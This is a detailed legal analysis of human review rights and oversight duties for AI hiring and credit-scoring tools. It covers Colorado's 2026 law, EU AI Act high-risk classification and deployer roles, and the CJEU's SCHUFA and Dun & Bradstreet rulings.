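For that review, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the employer to designate a trained reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must look at the relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors. These requirements resemble the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act, including resistance to automation bias. But the reviewer sees only the cases people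 bring, and the definition gives them no power to stop the system.

Unlike California, Colorado does not exempt a system because a human makes the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the duties apply whenever an output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives an example close to the job-matching service. Software ranks several hundred applications for an employer, and the hiring manager looks at the ranking and mainly interviews the people at the top. Under the adopted rules, the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome. If it did, the applicants would have their rights even though the manager chose whom to interview.

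These rights have three weaknesses. Applicants can correct a wrong date in their employment history but not the fit score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", although the National Law Review reports that it must support a refusal with specific evidence. And the law creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

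### The rights compared with oversight of the system

| Measure | Who acts | When | Scope | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Overseer whom the deployer appoints | While the system is in use | Single outputs and the whole system | Override outputs, stop the system |
| AI Act, explanation (Article 86) | Affected person asks, deployer answers | After the decision | One case | Learn the reasons |
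| AI Act, complaint (Article 85) | Anyone complains, authority investigates | After a suspected breach | One case or the whole system | Authority can order changes |
| Platform Work Directive, oversight (Article 10) | Trained staff at the platform | Ongoing, with an evaluation at least every two years | Whole system | Override decisions; platform must fix or drop the system if necessary |
| Platform Work Directive, review (Article 11) | Worker or representative asks, platform replies | After the decision | One case | Correction or compensation if the decision infringed rights |
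| California, opt-out | Affected person | Before the decision | One case | Avoid the automated decision |
| California, appeal | Affected person asks, human reviewer decides | After the decision | One case | Reviewer can overturn the decision |
| UK, human intervention | Affected person asks, organisation responds | After the decision | One case | Contest the decision before a human |
| Colorado, human review | Affected person asks, human reviewer decides | After an adverse decision | One case | Reviewer can change the decision |

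Most of the individual rights let a person make a request but leave the decision to someone else. Even in the places that come closest to letting user control substitute for human oversight, an organisation that offers a review must provide a person who can deal with the case. The maker of the job-matching service can build the request form, but the employer has to supply the reviewer. The California opt-out is the exception because it needs no reviewer, though it does need another way to make the decision.

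### Are individual rights the stronger safeguard?

Supporters of individual rights can point out that an overseer works for the organisation whose decisions they are supposed to question. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, Article 26 of the AI Act does not protect overseers from dismissal. A rejected applicant has no such conflict of interest, and has a reason to pursue an error that a recruiter with hundreds of other applications would readily ignore.

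Individual rights are also easier to check from outside. An applicant can tell whether an employer answered a request, but not whether its overseers are competent. Luitel, who builds compliance programmes for companies, makes a similar point about Colorado, where he thinks the new law dropped most of the company procedures and kept the rights that a regular person can use. He cites the votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House as a sign of what lawmakers would accept. The votes are good evidence that the compromise was politically acceptable, but they don't show that it protects people better than the 2024 law would have.

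Explanations can also lead to stronger remedies. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for Article 86, argues that without explanations, people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions and companies risk using AI without adequate scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A company that expects to have to justify its decisions may also take more care in making them.

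These rights put the work on the person with the least information. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules, the master's student Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, not just be invited to appeal. But according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft rules of October 2026 removed an explicit duty to disclose the "principal reasons" for an adverse outcome. They also gave the employer up to 45 days to complete a review, by which time it may have filled the job.

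In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the service wrongly rejected 520 suitable people. If one in ten of them asks for a review and the reviewers reverse 60% of those rejections, the reviews correct about 31 of the 520 errors, or 6%. If one in ten of the 6,000 unsuitable applicants also asks, the reviewers receive 652 requests, of which only 52 (8%) come from people who should have passed. Reviewers who find that the system was right 92% of the time may well start to trust it too much.

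An overseer who has the CV-reading software fixed corrects all 120 rejections due to wrong data. For individual reviews to correct as many at the same success rate, 200 of the 520 applicants would have to ask for one. This comparison assumes that the overseer finds the fault, and an employer with careless overseers might correct fewer than the 31. Individual review is also the better remedy for an unusual case that only the applicant can explain.

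How much work falls on the individual depends partly on how lawmakers design the right. Under the Platform Work Directive, a suspended courier receives written reasons without asking, can talk to a contact person and, where national law allows it, can have a representative request the review. A representative who handles many such cases may also notice a common cause. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a job applicant has to ask for an explanation and then find another law that lets them act on it.

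## Whether advisory or user-run tools count as high-risk

The right to an explanation and the duty to provide human oversight both apply only to high-risk systems. The maker of the job-matching service could avoid both by showing that its service is not high-risk. It might argue that the score is only advice, which the employer may ignore, or that applicants run the service themselves because they manage their own profiles.

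The most detailed official guidance on these arguments is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but released this draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. As of 20 November, it had not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, written before the consultation closed, mentions no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

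Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Secure Privacy expects the authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that classifies its system differently will need a well-documented reason.

### Purpose decides, and human involvement does not

The maker must determine whether its software is an AI system under the Act, whether the software's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and whether Article 6(3) exempts it. An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model that has learned from past applications to predict who will fit a job clearly does this.

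The European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" in Annex III broadly, to cover any assessment of a person's suitability, merit or potential, including a score or a ranking. The assessment only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision, for example by putting some applicants at the top of a list.

Paragraph 70 of the draft addresses the argument that a tool is not high-risk if it only gives advice. Only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III, and having a human in the process does not change that purpose. Otherwise, a recruiter's power to override the score would exempt the service from Article 14, which is meant to make that power effective.

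Under paragraph 71, human involvement can provide limited support for the exemption, as evidence of the task the system performs. If a recruiter has already written an assessment and the software only tidies the wording, the recruiter's finished work helps show that the software's role is minor. But a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring human involvement.

Summaries of the draft can make this point unclear. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes one exemption as covering a preparatory task for an assessment "that remains subject to meaningful human review". The condition does not contain those words, and a reader could wrongly take them to mean that a real power to override the system removes its high-risk status.

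Labels don't help much either. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the system promotes them. If a provider's terms said "not for hiring decisions" but it sold the tool to recruiters as a quicker way to build a shortlist, the sales pitch would count against it. An "advisory" label is weaker than such an exclusion because it doesn't rule out use in hiring.

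### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system that falls under Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets at least one of four conditions. The July 2026 amendments to Article 6 concern only the product route, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the conditions are the same as in 2024. The European Commission interprets them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights:

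- **Narrow procedural task.** The system changes the format of data, sorts documents into fixed categories or finds duplicates. Software may sort school applications by the grade a child is applying for. Once it labels material as more or less useful, or gives it a score, it is doing more than this.
- **Improving a completed human activity.** A person has finished a piece of work, and the system refines the result. It may flag a contradiction in a recruiter's report, but it may not propose a substantially different conclusion or change anyone's legal or economic position.
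- **Detecting patterns in decisions.** The system compares finished decisions with earlier ones and points out inconsistencies. It may not propose a new assessment of its own, and a person must properly review a case before changing the result.
- **Preparatory task.** The system does groundwork before the assessment begins, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

The provider decides for itself whether its system meets a condition for exemption. It must record its reasoning before the system goes on the market, including why the system does not profile people, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer could find out there whether the provider has claimed an exemption, though the entry would not prove that the claim was right.

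Market surveillance authorities can reassess the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. If the exemption is valid, none of the high-risk duties apply to the provider or the deployer, so nobody has to assign an overseer.

### Why a fit score is not preparatory

The preparatory exemption looks the most promising for the job-matching service, because the recruiter receives the score before deciding. But that timing is not enough, because the European Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision.

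Paragraph 108 distinguishes general input from an evaluation of the particular case. The Commission's example of general input is a tool for officials who decide on public benefits. It shows them the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines, but does not analyse anyone's claim. A comparable hiring tool might show a recruiter the legal requirements for a post and the company's interview guide. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays what the Commission calls a "decisive role", so it cannot be preparatory.

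The distinction is clearer in terms of whether the output already answers the question the recruiter has to judge, which is whether this applicant is suitable for this job. An interview guide leaves that question open, whereas a score of 34 out of 100 answers it, and the recruiter sees the score before opening the application. "Decisive" is an overstatement if it means that the recommendation always settles the matter, since a recruiter may reject it. The classification doesn't depend on how often recruiters follow the score, which is an empirical question.

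### A list of conditions and a test of influence

The idea of "material influence" underlies the four conditions. Under the Act's Recital 53, a system lacks such influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. Paragraph 88 of the draft does not make clear how this idea relates to the conditions.

According to that paragraph, the conditions are exhaustive. Meeting one is enough even if certain risks remain, and the provider need not separately assess whether the system is risky. But the same paragraph requires providers to interpret the conditions in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome. It is therefore unclear whether a tool that formally meets a condition but still influences decisions counts as high-risk.

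The digital rights group CDT Europe wants such a tool to remain high-risk, according to the CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. DLA Piper reads the existing draft similarly, as requiring no material influence whichever condition the system meets. A provider that wants certainty would prefer the opposite reading, in which it only has to check its product against the list of conditions.

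A strict test, under which any effect on the outcome rules out an exemption, would conflict with exemptions the Commission accepts. One tool it treats as exempt checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. If a law firm needs someone with bar membership and the tool returns "not confirmed", that result could end the application. The pattern-detection condition goes further, because it allows a system's comparison to inform a human review that replaces the original assessment. Under the strict test, this condition would cover hardly anything.

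The list and the test fit together better if "substance" means the judgement about a person's merits. On this reading, the register check supplies a fact and the pattern detector prompts a person to look again, while a fit score supplies a judgement. This reading explains most of the hiring examples, but the final guidelines or a court might not adopt it.

A tool that shortens each CV to three lines is hard to classify. The task sounds procedural because it only changes how information is presented, but the recruiter may never see a qualification the tool left out. The Commission suggests that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment category, and none of its hiring examples covers a summary. A provider relying on the list alone would probably call the tool exempt, while an authority that first considered the tool's influence on hiring decisions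 might well disagree.

It is also unclear whether intended or actual influence counts. DLA Piper describes a test based on the system's effect where it is deployed rather than its stated purpose, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) calls actual influence on employment decisions the key consideration. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 70, which makes intended purpose the only criterion. But several examples in the draft give the law firms some support, because they mention that recruiters or caseworkers rely heavily on an output in practice.

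These statements are compatible if the provider has to judge, before selling the system, what role its output will play when customers use it as intended. How recruiters usually treat scores is relevant to that judgement, but one employer's habits are not. Suppose one employer reads all 30 applications for a post and only glances at the scores, while another receives 1,000 and opens only the 50 with the highest scores. If classification depended on the scores' actual influence, the same service might be exempt for one customer and high-risk for the other, and the provider could not classify it before the sale.

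### Profiling rules out the exemption

The exemption would not be available even if the maker could show that its score is preparatory, because a system that profiles people can never qualify for it. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. The European Commission breaks the definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

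Using personal data is not profiling by itself. Sorting people by age or height need not involve predicting or judging anything about them. A customs system that uses information about traders to assess the risk of a shipment evaluates the goods, not a person. The job-matching service, by contrast, uses an applicant's work history to predict how well they would do a job, so it meets all three elements of profiling.

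None of these elements depends on whether the person agreed. An applicant who consents to the score, chooses the data and corrects every entry has still been profiled, even if their control makes the profile more accurate.

A tool can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's earlier recruitment decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. The system might otherwise be exempt under the pattern-detection condition, but it profiles the recruiters. Makers would therefore need to take care when designing such features to help employers supervise their staff.

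If an AI system already falls under Annex III, profiling removes an exemption from high-risk classification. It does not affect the classification of systems outside that list. This matters for tools that applicants use for themselves, because many of them profile the applicant too.

### Splitting a system into parts

A provider might try to separate the sensitive function from the rest by selling one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that calculates a score and a third that displays a shortlist. The CV module might look procedural on its own, and the display module might contain no AI.

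The European Commission treats several AI systems as a single high-risk system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. An agent that reads CVs therefore isn't exempt if it passes its results to another agent that ranks the applicants.

Separable parts can still be exempt. A calendar tool that only finds a time for an interview doesn't become high-risk just because the employer also uses a ranking tool. It probably would become high-risk if it received the applicants' scores and offered the few available slots to the highest-scoring applicants first.

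### The Commission's hiring examples

The European Commission's web page *Employment* gives the same hiring examples as the draft. The table lists some of them, plus one that appears only in the draft, a tool for writing job descriptions.

| Tool | Output | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job matching for recruiters | Scores, rankings or fit categories | High-risk | A primary input to the decision, although recruiters can override it |
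| Background checks | Risk scores or alerts about individual applicants | High-risk | Influences who advances, and profiles applicants |
| Assessment of applicants' answers | Score and ranking for interview invitations | High-risk | Performs the core evaluation |
| Job descriptions, where the AI chooses the required skills | Description and requirements | High-risk | Can substantially affect who succeeds |
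| Job descriptions based on a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | Description | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Accreditation checks | "Confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Interview scheduling | Proposed times and reminders | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Audit of past hiring with anonymised data | Possible bias or inconsistency | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |

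Background checks are the clearest example of human review that may not affect the outcome. A caseworker is supposed to review each file, but an employer with many applicants may exclude those marked "high risk", or put them at the bottom of the pile, before anyone reads their files. An unexplained gap in employment can trigger an alert, and if the software misread the CV, a caseworker who never reaches the file can't discover the error.

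The line between organising information and selecting people is less clear. The Commission exempts software that arranges the contents of CVs in a searchable database for recruiters. It classes a tool as high-risk when an agency uses it to search its own CV database and other sources and to generate a shortlist from criteria such as years of experience. In the exempt case, the recruiter appears to do the selecting. But a database has to show its results in some order, and if it puts the "most relevant" applicants first, it is hard to see how it differs from a ranking tool.

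The draft's explanation of the CV database doesn't help, since it calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the point for preparatory tasks. The final version should correct this, because a preparatory task has to come before the assessment, while a procedural one can take place during it.

### Tools that the candidate runs

A person's control over a tool affects its classification when that person is the one using it. The European Commission places two kinds of job-search software outside the recruitment category: software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and software that compares a candidate's CV with a job description and suggests changes that could improve their chance of an interview.

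Both tools fall outside the high-risk category for the same reasons. The candidate starts and manages their use and is the only one who receives the output. The employer has no control over them, and they operate outside the recruitment process. The Commission accepts that these tools may indirectly affect who gets a job, so a small effect isn't the reason they fall outside the category. A good CV-advice tool might change a candidate's prospects more than a ranking that the recruiter barely reads.

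It makes sense to treat the CV adviser and a ranking tool differently. A candidate can reject the adviser's bad suggestion before anybody else sees it, but an applicant may never learn about a ranking tool's bad assessment, and the recruiter may have no reason to doubt it.

A settings page does not give applicants this kind of control, because the employer still decides that applicants will be assessed and receives the result. The Commission gives the example of a platform where consumers find self-employed people for various tasks, and classifies the tool that ranks the workers as high-risk. Its reasoning does not depend on whether the workers write their own profiles, as they often do on such platforms.

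The category of candidate-run tools is narrow. It excludes an employment agency's software that recommends vacancies to jobseekers, even if it uses the same model as a candidate's own tool. The Commission classes the agency's software as high-risk because caseworkers use its recommendations, which affect the vacancies that jobseekers see and the candidates that employers receive.

A workplace example suggests that where a tool's output goes matters even when the affected person doesn't run the tool. A company may use AI to assess employees' progress in voluntary training. The tool is high-risk if the results feed into appraisals or eligibility for promotion, but not if it gives feedback only to the employee and the company doesn't use the results to appraise anyone.

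Job websites are harder to classify. A candidate who asks a site to rank vacancies appears to be running the tool. But Annex III also covers targeted job advertisements, and a system that profiles people to target them is always high-risk. A site might show a list of "recommended jobs" that combines the best matches for the candidate with vacancies that employers have paid to promote to similar candidates. None of the hiring examples covers such a list. The candidate would start the search but would not be the only one managing it.

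### Following the score from applicant to employer

The job-matching service could have several versions using the same model. In the most private version, an applicant enters their work history and only they see the score for how well they fit each vacancy. This version closely resembles the Commission's vacancy-ranking example and is probably outside Annex III, even though it profiles the applicant.

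Suppose an applicant copies their score into a cover letter. This shouldn't change the system's classification if the provider neither intended nor encouraged it, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. If the provider advertises that "a high score will impress employers", it has a much weaker case for keeping the same classification.

A "share my score" button makes a service harder to classify, and none of the Commission's hiring examples covers one. The service is probably high-risk from the moment it offers the button, because the output no longer goes only to the applicant and the maker built the button to show recruiters an evaluation. The maker could say that applicants are still in control because they decide whether to press it. But their freedom to keep the score private is limited, since an employer that receives scores from most applicants may draw conclusions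 about the rest.

If the service automatically sends every score to the employer, it becomes the matching tool that the Commission expressly classes as high-risk. Hiding the scores would not change that classification if the service still used them to order the applications, because the Commission counts prioritising certain applicants as evaluation. An employer who sees only an ordered list might even rely on the assessment without realising there was one.

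The maker could also offer employers a version that doesn't assess applicants. It would pass on each applicant's unaltered employment history, perhaps with degrees sorted into standard categories, and list applications in the order they arrived. That version has a good chance of being exempt or outside Annex III, but employers may not want to pay for it, since the score is the main reason for using the service.

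If the maker sells a private version to applicants and a scoring version to employers, it needs to keep them separate. If the employer's version uses scores that the private version calculates, the rule on split systems would probably treat the two as one system. When one company calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders, it is also unclear which organisation must provide the oversight.

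### How wide the exemption should be

Businesses have reasons to want a wider exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, draw up detailed technical documentation, check that it meets the rules and register it. Documentation is harder to add after development than to prepare along the way. A small company whose tool helps recruiters only modestly may decide the product isn't worth the expense. Mondaq's *Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines On Identifying "High-risk" AI Systems Under Article 6* warns that companies that classify their systems too cautiously face unnecessary costs and slower innovation, and may miss their market.

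The industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. DIGITALEUROPE wants to delay parts of the Act, and its estimate covers the whole Act, so it doesn't show how much a wider exemption would save. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Official Journal of the European Union that the burden was heavier than expected, but they attributed this to the same delays that led them to postpone the high-risk rules, and they left Article 6(3) unchanged.

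Uncertainty is also a problem. BSA (2025), a software industry association, told the Commission that vague or overly broad definitions could cover low-risk systems that businesses commonly use. In its response to the draft, BSA (2026) asked for more legal certainty and a risk-based interpretation. The complaint has some merit where the draft combines a closed list with a general test of influence, because a provider can read every condition carefully and still not know whether a CV summary is exempt. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) also notes that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect and comes with its own duties.

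The main argument for a narrow exemption is that a wide one would be easy to abuse. Providers classify their own systems and save money when they decide a system is not high-risk. If an "advisory" label or an override button were enough for an exemption, almost every provider of a hiring tool could add one without changing how the tool works. Applicants would then lose the protection of an assigned overseer and the right to an explanation because of a feature that nobody had to test. CDT Europe says some examples in the draft guidelines already wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. It wants the guidelines to put more emphasis on automation bias, the CADE Project reports.

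Under a narrow exemption, a tool that does little harm will sometimes face the full set of duties. Article 14 of the Act eases this problem somewhat once a tool is classified as high-risk, because it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks and context. An employer that reads every application anyway can meet that requirement with less effort than one that rejects hundreds of people by score. But the conformity assessment and much of the paperwork are still required, so proportionate oversight addresses only part of the businesses' complaint.

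A wider exemption would make no difference to the job-matching service as long as it profiles applicants for employers. The European Commission notes in the draft that it can add or modify conditions in Article 6(3) without a new law. But the rule on profiling is separate from those conditions and would still apply. The maker's realistic choices are to comply with the high-risk rules or stop giving employers an assessment of the applicants.

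Outsiders would also be able to check less about a tool that only applicants use. A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system, but a provider whose tool falls outside Annex III has neither duty. A provider that wanted to avoid attention would therefore do better to describe its product as a tool for candidates than to claim that it performs a minor task for employers. Authorities would have to find out who receives the scores, since the EU database would have no entry for the tool.

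## Who must oversee a system when another organisation decides

A company that scores job applicants for employers can hardly deny that its service is high-risk, but it can still argue that someone else is responsible for oversight because it only advises the employer, who makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA once made much the same argument about banks.

The argument is partly right, because the person who can refuse to follow a score usually works for the organisation that makes the final decision. But the AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to appoint people to do it, and neither is necessarily the organisation that decides.

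### What makes an organisation a deployer

A deployer uses a system "under its authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an organisation has this authority if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. It doesn't need technical control, as long as it decides what to use the system for and how. An employer can therefore be the deployer of a scoring service that runs entirely on the maker's servers.

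Employees who use a system on their company's instructions are not separate deployers. A company also remains the deployer if contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control. If an employer pays a freelance recruiter to check the system's scores, the employer must still ensure that the recruiter has the competence, training and authority to do so.

In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. An organisation that merely receives AI-generated content, without authority over the use of the system that generated it, is not a deployer either. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) infers that a brand is probably a deployer if it selects the tools, sets their parameters or directs the use of AI.

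These guidelines are not binding, and they concern Article 50, which covers matters such as labelling deepfakes. They still matter for hiring because they interpret the definition of a deployer that the high-risk rules also use. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which may address the question more directly.

The comparison between an advertisement and a fit score is also imperfect. The client receives an advertisement as a finished product, whereas a score is useful to the employer only for choosing between applicants. The employer's use of the score is therefore a bigger part of the system's purpose than the client's use of the advertisement.

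### From the maker to the decision-maker

The table applies this test to five ways of organising the job-matching service. The entries are inferences from the Act and the guidelines, since no court has ruled on any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer | Who must assign oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer scores applicants through its own account | Maker | Employer | Employer |
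| An agency operates the service on the employer's behalf and under its control | Maker | Employer | Employer |
| An agency chooses to use the service and sends the employer the scores | Maker | Agency, possibly also the employer | Agency, and the employer if it is a deployer |
| The maker runs the service itself and sells the scores | Maker | Maker, possibly also the employer | Maker, and the employer if it is a deployer |
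| An agency adapts a general chatbot to score applicants and sends the employer the scores | Agency | Agency, possibly also the employer | Agency, and the employer if it is a deployer |

In every row, the employer makes the final choice among the applicants it hears about, but it is clearly responsible for assigning oversight only in the first two. The maker's argument is strongest in those two rows, but even there the maker remains the provider and must design the service so that the employer's staff can oversee it.

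The argument is weakest when the maker runs the service itself. A maker that decides to score applicants and chooses how is using the system under its own authority, so it has to appoint its own overseer, whatever the employer does.

The last row applies the rule in the European Commission's *Article 25* that a company which turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an AI agent to sift CVs. An agency that does this with a chatbot is responsible for building an override button, and can't blame the chatbot's developer if there isn't one.

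### What each organisation must pass on

Oversight depends on information that often comes from another company. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, the system's level of accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where relevant, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and how to interpret its output.

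For the job-matching service, this might mean telling deployers that scores are less reliable for people with foreign diplomas and that a recruiter should read those applications in full.

The provider may also depend on other companies for models or components. Article 25(4) requires the provider and these suppliers to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. This rule does not cover suppliers of free and open-source components, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

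If another company becomes the provider, the original provider must normally cooperate with it. Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this can include providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider need not provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agency that adapts a chatbot despite such a condition would have all the provider's duties but no right to the original developer's documentation.

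Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the provider if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk. They must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty applies to an agency that chooses which CVs to feed into the service, but not to an employer that only receives the results.

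The rules are weak where a deployer passes results to a client that is not itself a deployer. Article 13 requires providers to give information to deployers, and Article 25(4) covers a provider's suppliers. Neither requires an agency to pass the instructions on to an employer that merely receives a score.

### When the agency runs the system and the employer sees a number

Suppose an employer asks a recruitment agency to find a warehouse manager and leaves the method to the agency. The agency scores 400 applications with the job-matching service, which undervalues foreign diplomas. It then sends the employer the names and scores of the top 20 applicants.

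The agency has the instructions, the profiles and the logs, so it can discover the fault, but it can't make the employer interview anyone. The employer chooses whom to interview, but it knows only that one applicant scored 91 and another 74. Once the scores have left the agency, nobody can both recognise the mistake and correct the decision.

The employer also can't help the 380 applicants (95% of the total) it never hears about. The agency has in effect rejected them, even if its contract calls the list a recommendation, so the employer decides on at most 20 people.

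The agency can partly solve this by overseeing the scoring before it sends the list. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which is separate from the hiring decision. A trained person at the agency could notice that applicants with foreign diplomas score badly, read their applications and add some of those applicants to the list, all without the authority to hire anyone. So the employer's final say does not excuse the agency from appointing an overseer.

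The employer needs an overseer too only if it is a deployer. The guidelines' reference to responsibility for "outputs" suggests that it could be, since choosing between applicants by their scores is what the system is for. But treating every recipient as a deployer would cover clients who don't know that AI was involved, and would be hard to reconcile with the advertising example.

Whether the employer must oversee the system probably depends on what it asked the agency for. If it requests scores, sets a minimum of 70 or tells the agency to give more weight to shift work, it is helping to decide how to use the system. If it receives 20 names without knowing that software ranked them, it has made no such decision. An employer could try to avoid the duty by not asking how the agency chose the names, which is a good reason for the Commission to address this case in its guidelines on the value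 chain.

Credit scoring raises the same problem, but the Act gives a few more clues. Article 27, as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the deployer's processes and how it will implement human oversight. A credit agency that sells scores to many banks could hardly describe how each bank decides on loans, so this duty makes more sense if the bank is a deployer.

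Article 26 also implies that some financial institutions will be deployers, because it lets them meet the duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in financial services law. This concession doesn't cover the separate duty to assign an overseer. But neither provision settles the question, because both also make sense for a bank that runs scoring software itself.

### The SCHUFA judgment

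The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the "we only advise" argument under the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency. SCHUFA compares people with others who have similar characteristics and calculates the probability that they will, for example, repay a loan. It sends this score to businesses such as banks.

A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the contractual decisions.

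The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low, so the score also significantly affected people.

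The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The score is then more than a preparatory step, even if the bank makes the final decision.

The Court mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to follow the rules on automated decisions or explain the logic of its score. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information, so each company could send the customer to the other.

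If employers draw strongly on the job-matching service's scores, its maker needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the applicants' explicit consent, and must then offer human intervention itself. Relying on consent would therefore require the maker to provide the human involvement that it says consent replaces.

The CJEU gave no percentage for how "strongly" a recipient must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* argues that a score may fall below the threshold if the recipient relies heavily on other factors, and the firm hopes that data protection authorities will clarify the phrase.

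This makes the maker's position depend on its customers. If one employer rejects everyone who scores below 50 and another reads every application before deciding, the same score may be an automated decision for the first employer's applicants but not for the second's. The maker has good reason to find out how employers use its scores instead of assuming they treat the scores as advice.

### Explaining a score made by someone else

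SCHUFA established when a score counts as a decision, but it left open how much the scoring company has to explain, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court had paused the case until it decided SCHUFA, and the Vienna court that referred it maintained its questions because SCHUFA didn't answer them.

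A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received indicated that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal.

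The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A comparable explanation for a job applicant might be that two more years of relevant experience would have raised their score from 48 to 63.

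Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The two judgments make it harder for a scoring company to leave its customer to explain a score. The company has the information, so it has to give the explanation. But this right belongs to the person assessed. A recruiter or loan officer deciding whether to trust a score can't use that right and needs the information the provider owes deployers under the AI Act. CK needed to know why she got her result, whereas an overseer needs to know how often the system is wrong and for whom.

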